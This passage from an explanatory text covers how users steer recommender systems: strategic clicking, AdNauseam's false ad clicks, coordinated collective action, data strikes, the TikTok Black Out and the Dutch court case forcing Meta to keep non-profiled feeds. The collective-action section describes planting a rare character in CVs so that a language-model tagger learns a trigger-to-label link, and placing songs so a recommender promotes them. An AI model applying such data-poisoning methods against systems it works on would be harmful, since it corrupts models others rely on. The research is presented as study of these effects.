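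The platform's forecasts can go wrong when it considers a new algorithm. For example, a filter for toxic content might happen to catch the horror films she likes and the comedies she dislikes, and show them a tenth as often. In the platform's data, she is a horror fan who clicks on three in four horror films, regardless of which ones they are, so its engineers forecast almost no change. But the filtered horror feed would suit her badly. Once the system has relearned her tastes under the new algorithm, her best strategy is to click as if she were a comedy fan.

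| Case | What she sees | Clicks per 100 films |
|---|---|---|
| She clicks on everything she likes | Horror and comedy equally | 62.5 |
| She clicks only on horror she likes | Horror | 75 |
| Forecast with the filter | Horror | Just under 75 |
| Actual result with the filter | Comedy | About 91 |

The forecast is slightly below 75 because the service also shows a few films at random. An engineer who trusted the forecast would reject a filter that would have raised clicks by a fifth.

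A more detailed model of users can also reduce a platform's clicks. Suppose another viewer likes half the horror films and one comedy in ten, and the software assumes that each of its three types of user clicks on 99% of the films that type likes. By ignoring comedies, she passes for a horror fan and clicks on 50 of every 100 films she is shown. The engineers then add a fourth type, a casual viewer who clicks on a quarter of everything. This type fits her clicks better than the horror type does, so the software reclassifies her and shows her both genres equally. To pass for a horror fan again, she would have to click on about three-quarters of the horror films, including many she dislikes, which would leave her worse off than clicking on whatever she likes. She therefore clicks on whatever she likes, and the platform's clicks fall to 30 in every 100.

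The first result, that the platform never does worse with strategic users than with naive ones, holds only if the platform keeps the same algorithm and the same set of user types, and its interests are sufficiently aligned with the user's. They are aligned in the example because the platform values all clicks equally and the viewer clicks only on films she likes. If a comedy click were worth twice as much to the platform as a horror click, the platform would get 87.5 points when the first viewer clicked honestly and only 75 when she clicked strategically.

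The model also assumes that the platform announces its strategy first, and that the user understands it fully, has fixed tastes, and cares about where her feed ends up but not how long it takes to get there. These are strong assumptions, as the man talking loudly to his phone suggests. The paper says that misunderstanding would only make the effects worse, but leaves that case to later work. It proves that forecasts can fail badly even when the platform has a very detailed model of its users and the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one, but not that such cases are common.

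Companies might respond by relying on signals that users are less likely to manipulate, such as scrolling speed instead of likes. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry expect users to find out and adjust their scrolling too. They recommend offering several algorithms to choose from and better ways to give feedback, so that users have less reason to pretend. This is close to the responsiveness view, except that the company's incentive is better data.

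### Noise as protest

The horror fan wants better recommendations, but other users want the system to learn less about them. One participant in the music study described clicking "like" on YouTube videos they disliked, clicking "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, and leaving videos playing in an empty room. They used their subscriptions to find what they really wanted to watch.

The scholars Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum call such tactics obfuscation, meaning the production of misleading data to interfere with surveillance. Their case for it begins with an imbalance of power. Nissenbaum argues that opting out of online tracking is unrealistic for anyone who needs the internet for work or public services. *adnauseam baffle web trackers by obfuscating your movements online* (2015) describes obfuscation as a way for the weaker side to exploit a company's desire for data, much as aircraft in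 the Second World War dropped strips of chaff to confuse enemy radar. Brunton and Nissenbaum also set two ethical tests for people who build such tools: the aim must be laudable, and there must be no way to achieve it with fewer drawbacks.

AdNauseam, a browser extension that Nissenbaum created with Daniel Howe and Mushon Zer-Aviv, applies the idea to advertising. It hides advertisements from the user and clicks on them in the background. In *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, Howe and Nissenbaum explain why they wanted more than an ordinary ad blocker. They regard privacy as a collective good, like clean air, and a blocker protects only the person who installs it, whereas false clicks might make everyone's data less valuable. They also wanted a protest that the advertising industry would notice.

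Those two aims conflict, because a protest works best when its target can see it, but a company that sees the false clicks can discard them. Howe and Nissenbaum therefore let users choose how many ads the software clicks on. They concede that at the highest setting, an advertising network may detect the tool and discard all of that user's clicks. This would stop the network from using those clicks to profile the user, but would not help anyone else.

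Critics accuse AdNauseam of dishonesty, waste and click fraud. Howe and Nissenbaum answer that fraudsters click to make money, while their users gain nothing financially. They add that, by default, the extension leaves ads alone on sites that commit to not tracking visitors. They do not claim to have settled whether some alternative would do less harm.

### Whether the noise survives

An ad network can discard false clicks, but it can also overcome random ones by collecting more data, without identifying which clicks are false. Random noise makes a person's interests harder to detect but doesn't erase them. In an invented example, a runner clicks on 4% of the ads for running gear and 1% of other ads. A program then clicks on a random tenth of the ads she left alone, which raises her apparent rates to 13.6% and 10.9%. Her rate for running gear is still higher, but to be reasonably sure of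 the difference, at two standard errors, the network would need to show her about 1,200 ads of each kind instead of about 215.

*HARPO* (2021), which proposes a rival tool, criticises AdNauseam on similar grounds. AdNauseam adds clicks at random, without taking account of the model that profiles the user, and *HARPO* judges the result neither principled nor stealthy. With AdNauseam's default settings, there may also be no genuine clicks to conceal from trackers. The user sees ads only on sites that do not track her, so trackers receive only false clicks, which do no more than spoil the wider data and serve as a protest.

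The published tests do not establish whether AdNauseam's clicks change the profiles that advertising networks keep. Howe and Nissenbaum compared it with other blockers and found that it contacted fewer outside companies and loaded pages faster than Adblock Plus, but did less well than uBlock Origin. These results show that it is a competent blocker. Howe and Nissenbaum left its effect on profiles to future work, which they said would need evidence that networks registered the clicks and changed their profiles as a result.

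Google says it can spot false clicks, but later tests found that Google did not filter out most of AdNauseam's clicks, according to Input's *use these privacy tools against googles invasive ad profiling*. But a click that passes the filter can still make little difference to what Google infers about a person.

Google had already defended itself more simply in January 2017, by banning AdNauseam from the Chrome store and stopping people from installing it manually. The makers had distributed more than 50,000 copies in the previous six months, most of them through that store. Google cited a rule that an extension must have a single purpose. Howe and Nissenbaum doubted this explanation, because other blockers that combined the same functions stayed in the store.

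### Used but not useful

The system does not absorb a false signal that the company detects and discards, unless the company uses it to train a better filter. The user may be content with that, since the company no longer profiles her from those clicks. But she also has no influence on the system, and its objective is unchanged.

The system absorbs an undetected false signal, because it records the signal and uses it to choose what to show next. Yet the signal may make the system perform worse, which the absorption thesis does not account for. Rouvroy and Berns hold that profiling systems improve by feeding their errors back in, but this works only if the errors can be detected. The viewer who pretends to dislike comedies ignores every comedy the service offers, so each new observation confirms the mistake. The service predicts her behaviour accurately and can detect the problem only if it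 changes its algorithm and her behaviour changes too.

Most false signals therefore make a system less accurate without changing what it optimises for. When the user is trying to get better recommendations, the platform may even benefit, as it does from the horror fan. Someone who feeds noise to a recommender also gets a worse feed, while someone who misleads an advertising network may lose nothing she wanted.

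Howe and Nissenbaum hope that many false clicks together will have a larger effect. Advertisers may have to pay for these clicks, and enough of them could push the industry towards either better filters or less tracking. A network that ignores a user's data to avoid false clicks also gives up the profile it meant to profit from. Losing one person's profile does a network little harm, so some users coordinate their signals instead of acting alone.

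## Coordinated action by groups of users

A large recommender learns from so many people that one user's clicks hardly affect it, but a thousand users who agree on what to click can produce a pattern that it will learn. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action and have found that surprisingly small groups can change what a model recommends. However, a group may get the recommendations it wanted without harming the platform, and even substantial harm to the platform may not change the objective that the recommender is trained to optimise.

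### How small a group can be

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, set out the basic theory. A fraction α of a platform's users forms a collective, and its members all change their data by an agreed rule before the company trains on it. The company therefore learns from a mixture

P = αP\* + (1 − α)P₀

where P₀ is the data that users would normally supply and P\* is the same data after the agreed change. The collective's success, S(α), is the share of cases in which the trained model does what the group wants. Its critical mass is the smallest α that reaches a chosen level of success.

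Suppose a website for freelancers uses software to tag CVs with skills. The members of a collective insert an unusual character into their CVs and label those CVs with the skill they want the software to recognise. They hope it will learn to connect the two, so that any CV containing the character gets the tag. If the software always picks the likeliest label given its training data, then

S(α) ≥ 1 − ξΔ(1 − α)/α

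Here ξ is the share of ordinary CVs that already contain the character. Δ ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest gap in probability between the most likely label and the wanted label on any such CV.

When Δ is 1, the amount subtracted is the number of outsiders who use the character divided by the number of members. If 1,000 people on a site with 100,000 CVs join the collective, and 99 of the other 99,000 happen to use the same character, the failure rate is at most 99/1,000, so the group succeeds at least 90.1% of the time. If only about ten outsiders used the character, 100 members would have almost the same guarantee. The members have to outnumber the outsiders who use the character, which is much easier than outnumbering everyone on the site.

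Hardt and his co-authors tested this on almost 30,000 CVs from a real freelance platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times. When members of the collective could change both the text and the labels of their CVs, fewer than 100 altered CVs were enough for near-perfect success. The collective needed a few hundred when members could change only the text, which may be the case on a real site if the company controls the labels. The position of the inserted character in a CV made little difference. Better-trained models were easier to influence, because a model that fits its data closely also fits the part the collective supplied.

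### Fans who add one song

Position matters far more in a playlist, where the model learns from the order of songs. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* how fans of a little-known artist could get a streaming service to recommend one of her songs to other listeners. They used a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users, and trained it on playlists that US Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017.

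The model chooses songs by dot product, as X's system does to find posts by strangers. It compares each candidate song with a single vector that represents the songs in the playlist so far and their order. Training raises the dot product between a sequence of songs and the songs that often come next.

Each fan in the study adds the new song once, to one existing playlist. If the fans put it in random places, it becomes slightly more likely to follow many different sequences, but may not make the recommended list after any of them. A song that just misses the list gets nothing. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner therefore devised two rules for choosing the position:

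- The fans count the songs in all their playlists and insert the new song directly before the most common one. Fans whose playlists lack that song use the next most common, and so on. The new song then appears repeatedly after similar sequences.
- Each fan finds the least popular song in the playlist and inserts the new song directly after it. Nearly half the tracks in the data occur in only one playlist, so a single insertion may be most of the evidence the model has about what should follow.

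The researchers measured the gain by dividing the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommended the song by the share of training playlists the fans had altered. They call this ratio "amplification". A value of 1 means the song appears in recommendations in proportion to the fans' effort.

| Playlists altered | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after least popular song | Share of other playlists reached by the second method |
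|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 (0.02%) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| About 1,000 (0.1%) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| About 2,000 (0.2%) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

A thousand well-placed additions reached almost twice as many playlists as 2,000 randomly placed ones. Putting the song at the same early position in every playlist was nearly useless, even with 2,000 playlists. The results varied a good deal from run to run, particularly for random placement, but careful placement clearly did better at all three sizes.

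As the group grows, each addition under the second rule has less effect, and the first rule becomes more effective. With about 20,000 playlists, or 2% of the total, the first rule reached an amplification of 10, meaning the model recommended the song for about a fifth of other playlists. A song that had become equally common without a campaign would have had an amplification of about 1.8.

The second rule requires the fans to know which songs are unpopular across the whole service. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner showed that fans could estimate this from public play counts. Although the counts came from 2024 and the playlists were at least seven years older, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information.

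Other listeners and artists lost very little. The displaced recommendations were for songs of all levels of popularity, and no other song's exposure changed systematically. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations displaced a song the listener would have wanted. The model's overall accuracy barely fell, and the fans' own recommendations stayed as relevant as before.

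So the fans get their result, the model is still trained to predict the next song, and the service loses almost nothing, which gives it little reason to stop them. But fans of a famous artist, or one person who owned thousands of playlists, could use the same method, which would make the competition for attention even more unequal. The experiment trained the model only once, without any defences. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulation of coordinated accounts, found that their influence depended on the dataset and the recommender, and was greatest when their activity matched what the ranking rewarded.

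### Protest as extra engagement

Some users coordinate to help other people. Book readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to interact more with marginalised authors whose work they think the app neglects. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) uses game theory to study when this helps and how it affects the platform.

The model starts from a table of users and items, as in matrix factorisation, where a "rating" can be any kind of interaction. The recommender has limited capacity to explore, so it learns only the strongest patterns in the table. A majority of users like popular items, and a minority like niche items that the majority ignores. If the minority's tastes form weak patterns, the recommender never learns them and recommends popular items that the minority doesn't want.

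A small example shows how a protest can correct this. There are 100 popular books with 1,000 fans each, and one niche book with 100 fans. Each fan rates their favourite book 5 and likes no other. In a table this simple, we can measure the strength of each pattern by summing its squared ratings, which gives 25,000 for each popular book and 2,500 for the niche one. If the recommender learns only patterns stronger than 10,000, it misses the niche book and recommends bestsellers to that book's fans.

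Now 2,000 majority readers, 20 from each popular book's following, give the niche book a rating of 3. This adds 2,000 × 3², or 18,000, and raises the book's total to 20,500. The paper's formula subtracts 3,000 because the new ratings partly overlap with the protesters' other tastes. The remaining 17,500 is well above the threshold, so the recommender learns the pattern and recommends the niche book to its fans.

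The protesters still get their own favourites, because they rated those 5 and the niche book 3. If they had rated the niche book too highly, the software would have misclassified them as its fans. The protest therefore works when enough people take part and rate the neglected item highly, but below their own favourites. Nobody's recommendations get worse, though fans of other niche books still receive bestsellers.

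The platform's gain is easy to calculate. If it values engagement, we can represent its payoff as the sum of all the ratings. Before the protest, the sum is 500,500. Afterwards it is 6,000 higher, because 2,000 people have each added 3. In general,

gain in engagement = η × number of protesters

where η is the rating each protester adds. A platform that values accurate recommendations gains as well, since 100 more readers now receive a book they like.

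The gain in engagement comes from the protesters' own activity, so the platform would get it even if they promoted a book that nobody wanted. The calculation also assumes that this activity is in addition to what they would have done anyway. Someone with half an hour to spend on TikTok may watch a neglected creator instead of a popular one, leaving total viewing unchanged.

Even so, the model makes the absorption thesis precise. The platform records the protest, gives the protesters what they wanted and does better on its existing measure. It therefore has no reason to change how it treats weak patterns, and the next neglected author will need another campaign. But that author's readers may reasonably care more about getting the book than about whether the platform benefits.

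Fedorova and colleagues then tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists of books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users to pick, from four young-adult books, the two that a reader had added to a shelf. They also chose ten authors whose new books the model rarely recommended when the alternatives were popular. To simulate a protest, they altered the histories of 80% of the readers whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books. In the altered histories, each reader added one of the ten authors' new books and interacted with earlier work by one, three or seven of the authors.

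Before the change, the model recommended the ten authors' books to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had shelved them, depending on the author. Afterwards, it recommended them to between 90% and 100%. Matthew Crow's book, for example, was recommended to one of its 15 readers before the change and to all 15 afterwards. The share of test users for whom the model got at least one book right fell by no more than 0.2%, but that measure is easy to score well on, because random guessing would get at least one right 83% of the time.

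Each author had only 10 to 26 readers. The bigger limitation is the assumption that 80% of the mainstream readers take part. Fedorova and colleagues expect a smaller share to work because the improvement was large, but they did not test this because retraining the model is expensive. In their survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. That is a substantial number, but they were not all promoting the same ten authors, as the 80% are assumed to do.

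### Two groups at once

A real platform may face several campaigns at the same time. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with two groups, each inserting its own special character to get a different job label. In one case, each group had a success rate near 100% when it acted alone, but the rate could fall to about 25% when both acted at once.

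The groups had chosen different characters, neither of which appeared in the original CVs. According to the theory for a single group, these should have been ideal signals. However, the software that splits text into units for the language model treated the two characters as identical, so the model received one signal with two contradictory labels. When the groups used characters that already appeared in a few CVs, the model could distinguish them, and at low levels of participation each group even helped the other.

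*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier bound to this kind of conflict by subtracting a second penalty. For two groups of equal size that want different labels, the penalty is at most the share of one group's CVs that carry the other's signal. If the signals are indistinguishable to the model, that share is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. This second penalty does not apply to groups that want the same label.

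Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings to the highest or lowest score. Two groups promoting different films helped each other, as did two groups trying to push films down the rankings. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even though their members came from sets of users with very different tastes. Group size mattered more than how similar the members were.

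These conflicts are one reason a failed campaign is poor evidence that the platform resisted it. The campaign may have failed because it conflicted with the actions of another group the organisers had never heard of.

### The TikTok Black Out

On 7 May 2020, Lex Scott, the founder of Black Lives Matter Utah, posted a TikTok video calling for a "Black Out" on 19 May, Malcolm X's birthday, to protest against what she and others saw as censorship of Black creators. Participants were to change their profile picture to a raised fist, follow at least one new Black creator and unfollow someone who did not support the movement, according to KVIA's *TikTokers stand in solidarity with black creators to protest censorship*. The Daily Dot reports that Scott also asked users to like only Black creators' posts. Unfollowing people and withholding likes could reduce engagement elsewhere, so the Black Out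 went beyond the additional activity that Fedorova and colleagues model.

At least one creator saw a large effect. Emily Barbour told McCluskey (2020), in *These TikTok Creators Say They're Still Being Suppressed*, that she gained about 65,000 followers that week, but that her audience then vanished overnight and a new post went about three hours before anyone saw it. Barbour thought TikTok was hiding her posts. The drop could also have happened because thousands of people stopped following an agreed rule, and one account's experience is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

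TikTok apologised on 1 June 2020 to Black users who had felt "unsafe, unsupported" or suppressed. By then, protests over the police killing of George Floyd had spread across the United States, and the app had shown zero views for the hashtags #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd. TikTok blamed a display error that also affected hashtags such as #cat. Fortune's *TikTok apologizes after being accused of censoring black users* (2020) links the apology to complaints about the #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd hashtags, so the Black Out was at most one cause of the apology.

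TikTok promised to support Black creators better, and a week later it published an account of how its recommender worked. It also said it was investing in moderation and a simpler appeals process. In July, creators were still reporting low view counts. Onani Banda, who had over 100,000 followers, said that two of her videos supporting Black Lives Matter had each drawn fewer than 6,000 views, mostly from people who had gone to her profile. TikTok "unequivocally" denied hiding posts without telling the users who made them. The creators' suspicion was understandable, because TikTok had previously admitted suppressing posts by disabled, LGBTQ and overweight users under what it called anti-bullying policies.

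The campaign brought some creators an audience for a few days and may have helped win the apology. The reports do not show that TikTok lost users or revenue because of it, or that the company changed the criteria it used to rank videos.

### Withholding the data

The Black Out mostly gave TikTok more signals to learn from, but users can also coordinate to supply fewer. Hardt and colleagues mention people who share a screenshot of a harmful post instead of the post itself, so that the platform's software will not promote the original. In a *data strike*, a group withholds or deletes its data to put pressure on a company.

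In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) distinguish a data strike from a boycott, in which people stop using the service altogether. Data strikers can keep using it while browsing privately, refusing to rate anything or deleting their history. This makes a strike possible for people who cannot afford an alternative to the service.

In one set of simulations, users went on strike by deleting their accounts and using a recommender as guests. Moderately large strikes reduced its accuracy to roughly that of the best recommenders in 1999. The strikers' own recommendations got worse because they were no longer personalised, and other users' got worse because the model had less data to learn from. Small strikes are much less promising, because losing a little data makes hardly any difference to a model that has a great deal of it.

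How well a strike works also depends on what happens to the data the company already has. The simulations assume that strikers can delete theirs and that the company then trains a new model without it. If the company keeps the old model, it keeps much of what it learned from them. *Data Leverage* (2020), a later paper on such tactics, argues that the effectiveness of strikes will depend on how well regulations can force companies to retrain or delete models. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, subject to exceptions, but erasing a record does not by itself remove its influence from a trained model.

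Without access to sales figures, Vincent and colleagues could not measure how much money a less accurate recommender would cost its owner. They cite surveys in which between 28% and 35% of people in Europe and the United States said they had boycotted a product or chosen one for political reasons. This suggests that many people are willing to act, but in a strike they would have to act against the same company at the same time and put up with worse recommendations until it responds.

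Unlike fans who insert a song or readers who promote a neglected author, strikers can state their demands separately from their data. They can therefore ask for things that no pattern of clicks could convey, such as a share of the profits or a different ranking objective. The company then has to decide whether meeting those demands would cost it more than the strike.

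## The legal right to a feed without profiling

A company facing a data strike can decide whether to meet the strikers' demands by considering what it would lose by refusing, but European law makes one demand mandatory for the largest platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), they must offer users a feed that isn't based on a profile of them, even if people then use the platform less. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court over how easy that feed must be to find and keep. Teenagers in the United States gained a similar option in December 2026 through a legal settlement.

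### What the three articles require

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, including Facebook and Instagram, to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her interests. A chronological feed of posts from accounts she follows still depends on her choice of accounts, but it involves no prediction about her.

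Under Article 27, a platform that offers several ways of ordering posts must let users select and change their preferred one directly and easily, on the screen where the ordering happens.

Article 25 of the DSA forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely. The preamble calls such designs "dark patterns" and includes those that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a design can break the rule unintentionally. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) notes that smaller platforms need not offer a feed without profiling but are still covered by the ban on dark patterns.

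### A choice that kept resetting

Meta had offered a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022. The summons in the case, summarised in Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), describes how hard it was to use. In Instagram's Android app, people saw only the Instagram logo, with no sign that other feeds existed. iPhone users saw a small arrow beside "For You", and Facebook users had to go to a separate menu.

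Whichever route users took to the chronological feed, Instagram automatically returned them to the profiled one when they closed and reopened the app. If they switched one post's comments to chronological order, the next post's comments still appeared in the profiled order. They also had to return to the profiled feed to reach their direct messages. Someone who opened the app ten times a day would have had to choose the chronological feed 3,650 times a year.

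Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that Bits of Freedom and other European groups first complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. After Meta refused its demands, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court in September for urgent, provisional orders through a fast procedure. The Dutch were to elect a new parliament on 29 October, and according to the summons, 55% of them got news through social media.

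On 2 October 2025, the court ruled that Meta was breaking the law. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* lists its findings for each screen:

| Screen | Was the choice direct and easy? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home and comments, iPhone and web | Yes | Users could switch on the same screen |
| Instagram home, Android | No | The switch was behind the logo |
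| Instagram Reels, all versions | No | The switch was behind a label or appeared only after a swipe |
| Facebook home | No | Users had to go through a menu |
| Facebook comments | Yes | Users could change "Most relevant" to "Latest" |
| Facebook Reels | No | There was no option without profiling |

The court also objected to the resets. It reasoned that a person who selects the chronological feed does so deliberately and does not reverse that choice by moving to another part of the app. Making her choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue", so the court held that the resets were a dark pattern. It gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices persist and to make the switch easy to reach on the screens where it was not. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

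The court rejected some of Bits of Freedom's demands. It refused to order a "Profiled" label above profiled feeds or a pop-up telling people about the alternative, and it dismissed the claims against Meta's American parent company and its Dutch sales office. It also refused to make Meta publish the relative importance of the factors in its rankings, which was the only demand that concerned how the profiled feed chooses posts.

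### Meta's defence

Meta told the court that it could not make the changes in two weeks, because they were radical and would take at least six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should lapse after the election, when the matter would no longer be urgent. In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri finds these arguments inconsistent, because an order that expired in weeks could not produce a change that took months. He concludes that Meta did not intend to comply at all. That may be too harsh, because lawyers often offer a court several defences in case one fails, and Meta's objection to the deadline had some merit.

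When Meta appealed, it asked for an extension until 31 January 2026. It said that the work affected the core of both platforms and had to pass privacy, security and other tests, as well as approval by Apple and Google. Bits of Freedom had described the work as a matter of menus and settings, and pointed out that X, Bluesky and LinkedIn already remembered such choices. On 28 October, the day before the election that had made the case urgent, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until 31 December. It accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks.

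Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, six days after the new deadline. The work took about three months, much longer than the court first allowed but only half of Meta's lowest estimate.

Meta's broader objection was that the issue is for the European Commission and other regulators at European level, "not for courts in individual countries". A single interpretation of the rules would be more practical for a company that runs one service across the European Union, and the lawsuit produced a feed for the Netherlands that differs from the one in neighbouring countries. But Fabbri points out that the DSA allows private lawsuits alongside the work of regulators, and that the Commission had given no detailed interpretation of the rule on switching feeds. Users would still have had the old design if they had waited for the Commission to act. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer,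 the lower house of parliament, that the court had interpreted existing European rules and had not set a stricter national standard.

### The appeals

One working day before the appeal hearing in January 2026, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. It still disagreed with the finding but said it would contest it in full proceedings rather than in the fast procedure. The hearing therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties.

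By then most Dutch users had the new controls, but Meta said that about 4% would not see them until mid-March because it was still fixing bugs. According to the summons, Facebook had 9.9 million users in the Netherlands and Instagram had 8.2 million, so 4% of either platform's users is more than 300,000 people. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) called this a small percentage but a significant number, and upheld the order.

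The judges also raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, a company that ignored the order from 1 January would have reached the old limit on 19 February and the new one on 10 April, after which it could have continued without paying more. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million, which would have taken almost three years to reach.

Bits of Freedom lost two other points. It argued that Instagram users would not understand the small arrow beside "For You", but the court thought people would recognise it as a common symbol for a drop-down menu. It also complained that useful functions disappeared when people chose the chronological feed, but the court did not consider this because Bits of Freedom had never based a claim on it.

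Meta then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly but does not reassess the facts. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026. According to Fabbri, a ruling for Meta could allow it to restore the old design in the Netherlands, while a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how other countries interpret the same legal articles.

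Someone also has to check that the switch works. In Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026), policy adviser Rejo Zenger writes that the organisation's staff had used Meta's platforms more in recent months than ever before, just to check whether Meta was obeying the court.

### A refusal outside the ranking formula

Later behaviour can outweigh a press of "Not interested", but it cannot override the choice of a chronological feed, because that feed does not use the ranking score. In a feed ordered by time, the garden photograph from the earlier example appears above the political taunt if the neighbour posted it later, no matter how many angry comments the user has left under taunts. Choosing this feed is similar to the firm correction that Trattner proposes, but it applies to the whole feed rather than to one topic.

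Meta honoured for a while a user's choice of a feed without profiling, but an unrelated action, such as reopening the app, then reset it. The refusal of profiling therefore worked much like an ordinary preference signal. The Dutch order made the choice last until the user changes it.

This kind of refusal binds the company but not the user, who can return to the profiled feed whenever she likes. That helps someone who tried the chronological feed out of curiosity and found it dull, but it is less helpful for someone who switched because she finds the profiled feed hard to stop watching.

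The three articles also do not prevent Meta from logging what a person watches in her chronological feed, although data protection law sets separate limits. Bits of Freedom says in its summons that Meta can use signals from Instagram to train Facebook's recommender. Her behaviour may therefore still help Meta predict what other people will do, or what she will do if she returns to the profiled feed.

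So Meta can record the refusal and honour it without changing the objective of its profiled feed. The refusal is still an exception to the absorption thesis, because better predictions by Meta cannot affect the order of posts for someone who stays in the chronological feed.

Meta had already left direct messages out of the feed without profiling before the lawsuit, so their loss was not a reaction to the ruling, although it looks like the kind of workaround one would expect from Boltanski and Chiapello's history. In its statement on the first judgment, Bits of Freedom argued that Meta steers people towards the profiled feed because it can show them more advertisements there based on their interests and behaviour. It remains unclear how much worse the law allows the alternative feed to be. Article 38 requires a feed without profiling but does not require it to have the same functions, and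 neither Dutch court decided whether removing them is a dark pattern.

### Protections for younger users

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending that platforms let children reset their recommended feeds in a lasting way. Unlike a feed without profiling, a reset still allows the recommender to draw new inferences.

In preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026, quoted by Fabbri, the Commission said that the company had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design to users' physical and mental wellbeing. It named highly personalised recommendations among the features that "fuel the user's urge to keep scrolling" and encourage compulsive use. That urge resembles what drives the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The findings, which are not a final decision, concern the default feed, which the right to switch does not change.

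American teenagers got their option through a legal settlement. In August 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 51 attorneys general settled a case accusing Meta of designing addictive products for children (ABC News, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). Meta agreed to pay between $12.1 billion and $17 billion over ten years (The News International, *What’s changing on Instagram, Facebook for teens after Meta’s $17B settlement?*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). The two agreements also require many changes to Facebook and Instagram.

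Instagram offers US users aged 13 to 17 a feed without recommendations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Teenagers can apply it to the home feed, to Reels or to both, and then see only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can make this feed the default, but the "For You" feed remains available.

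Adults can already open a separate "following" feed on Instagram, so the main gain for teenagers is that they can make it the default. *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026) stresses in its headline that no one else received the new option. An adult in Amsterdam and a 15-year-old in Chicago can now both keep a chronological feed, but most adults elsewhere cannot count on the same right.

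How much either of them finds there depends on whom they follow. As Mosseri said, friends' personal moments have moved to stories and private messages, so a teenager who follows mainly school friends may get a short, quiet home feed. Her Reels feed may run out if few of those friends post videos.

### How many people switch

Neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have published figures on how many people use these feeds. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users switch to a recommender without profiling. DLA Piper and Fabbri both end their discussions of the Dutch case by wondering whether people will use the choice it gave them.

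The default setting will probably matter a great deal, as it did when Meta let people hide their like counts. The rate was 0.72% when people had to choose to hide them and 35% when hiding was the default. Among Instagram's 8.2 million Dutch users, the same rates would mean about 59,000 people using a feed without profiling if they had to choose it, and 2.9 million if it was the default. Like counts are a much smaller matter than a whole feed, so these numbers are not a forecast, but they suggest that a feed people must seek out could attract a small fraction of those who would be content with it. The Dutch order leaves the profiled feed as the default, and so does the American settlement unless a teenager or parent changes it.

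Figures from before the Dutch ruling would also be a poor guide to what users wanted, because the resets would make interest in the chronological feed look lower than it was. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users always prefer the chronological feed, but each remembers to select it in only three sessions out of ten. If everyone opens the app equally often, the chronological feed accounts for 3% of sessions. Once the app saves their choice, the share rises to 10%, although nobody's preference has changed.

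Low take-up after the ruling would also be ambiguous. People may prefer the profiled feed, not know about the other one, or not want to lose the functions it lacks. The pop-up that Bits of Freedom requested would have helped separate these explanations by telling every user about the choice. Meta could still test them by showing such a message to a random group of users and offering some of them a chronological feed with all the usual functions.

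## What changes when people switch off the algorithm or leave

Experiments that assign feeds at random can also show how a feed changes the people who use it. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching the algorithm on changed some political opinions, but switching it off did not reverse those changes. Other researchers have paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for several weeks.

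### Seven weeks on X

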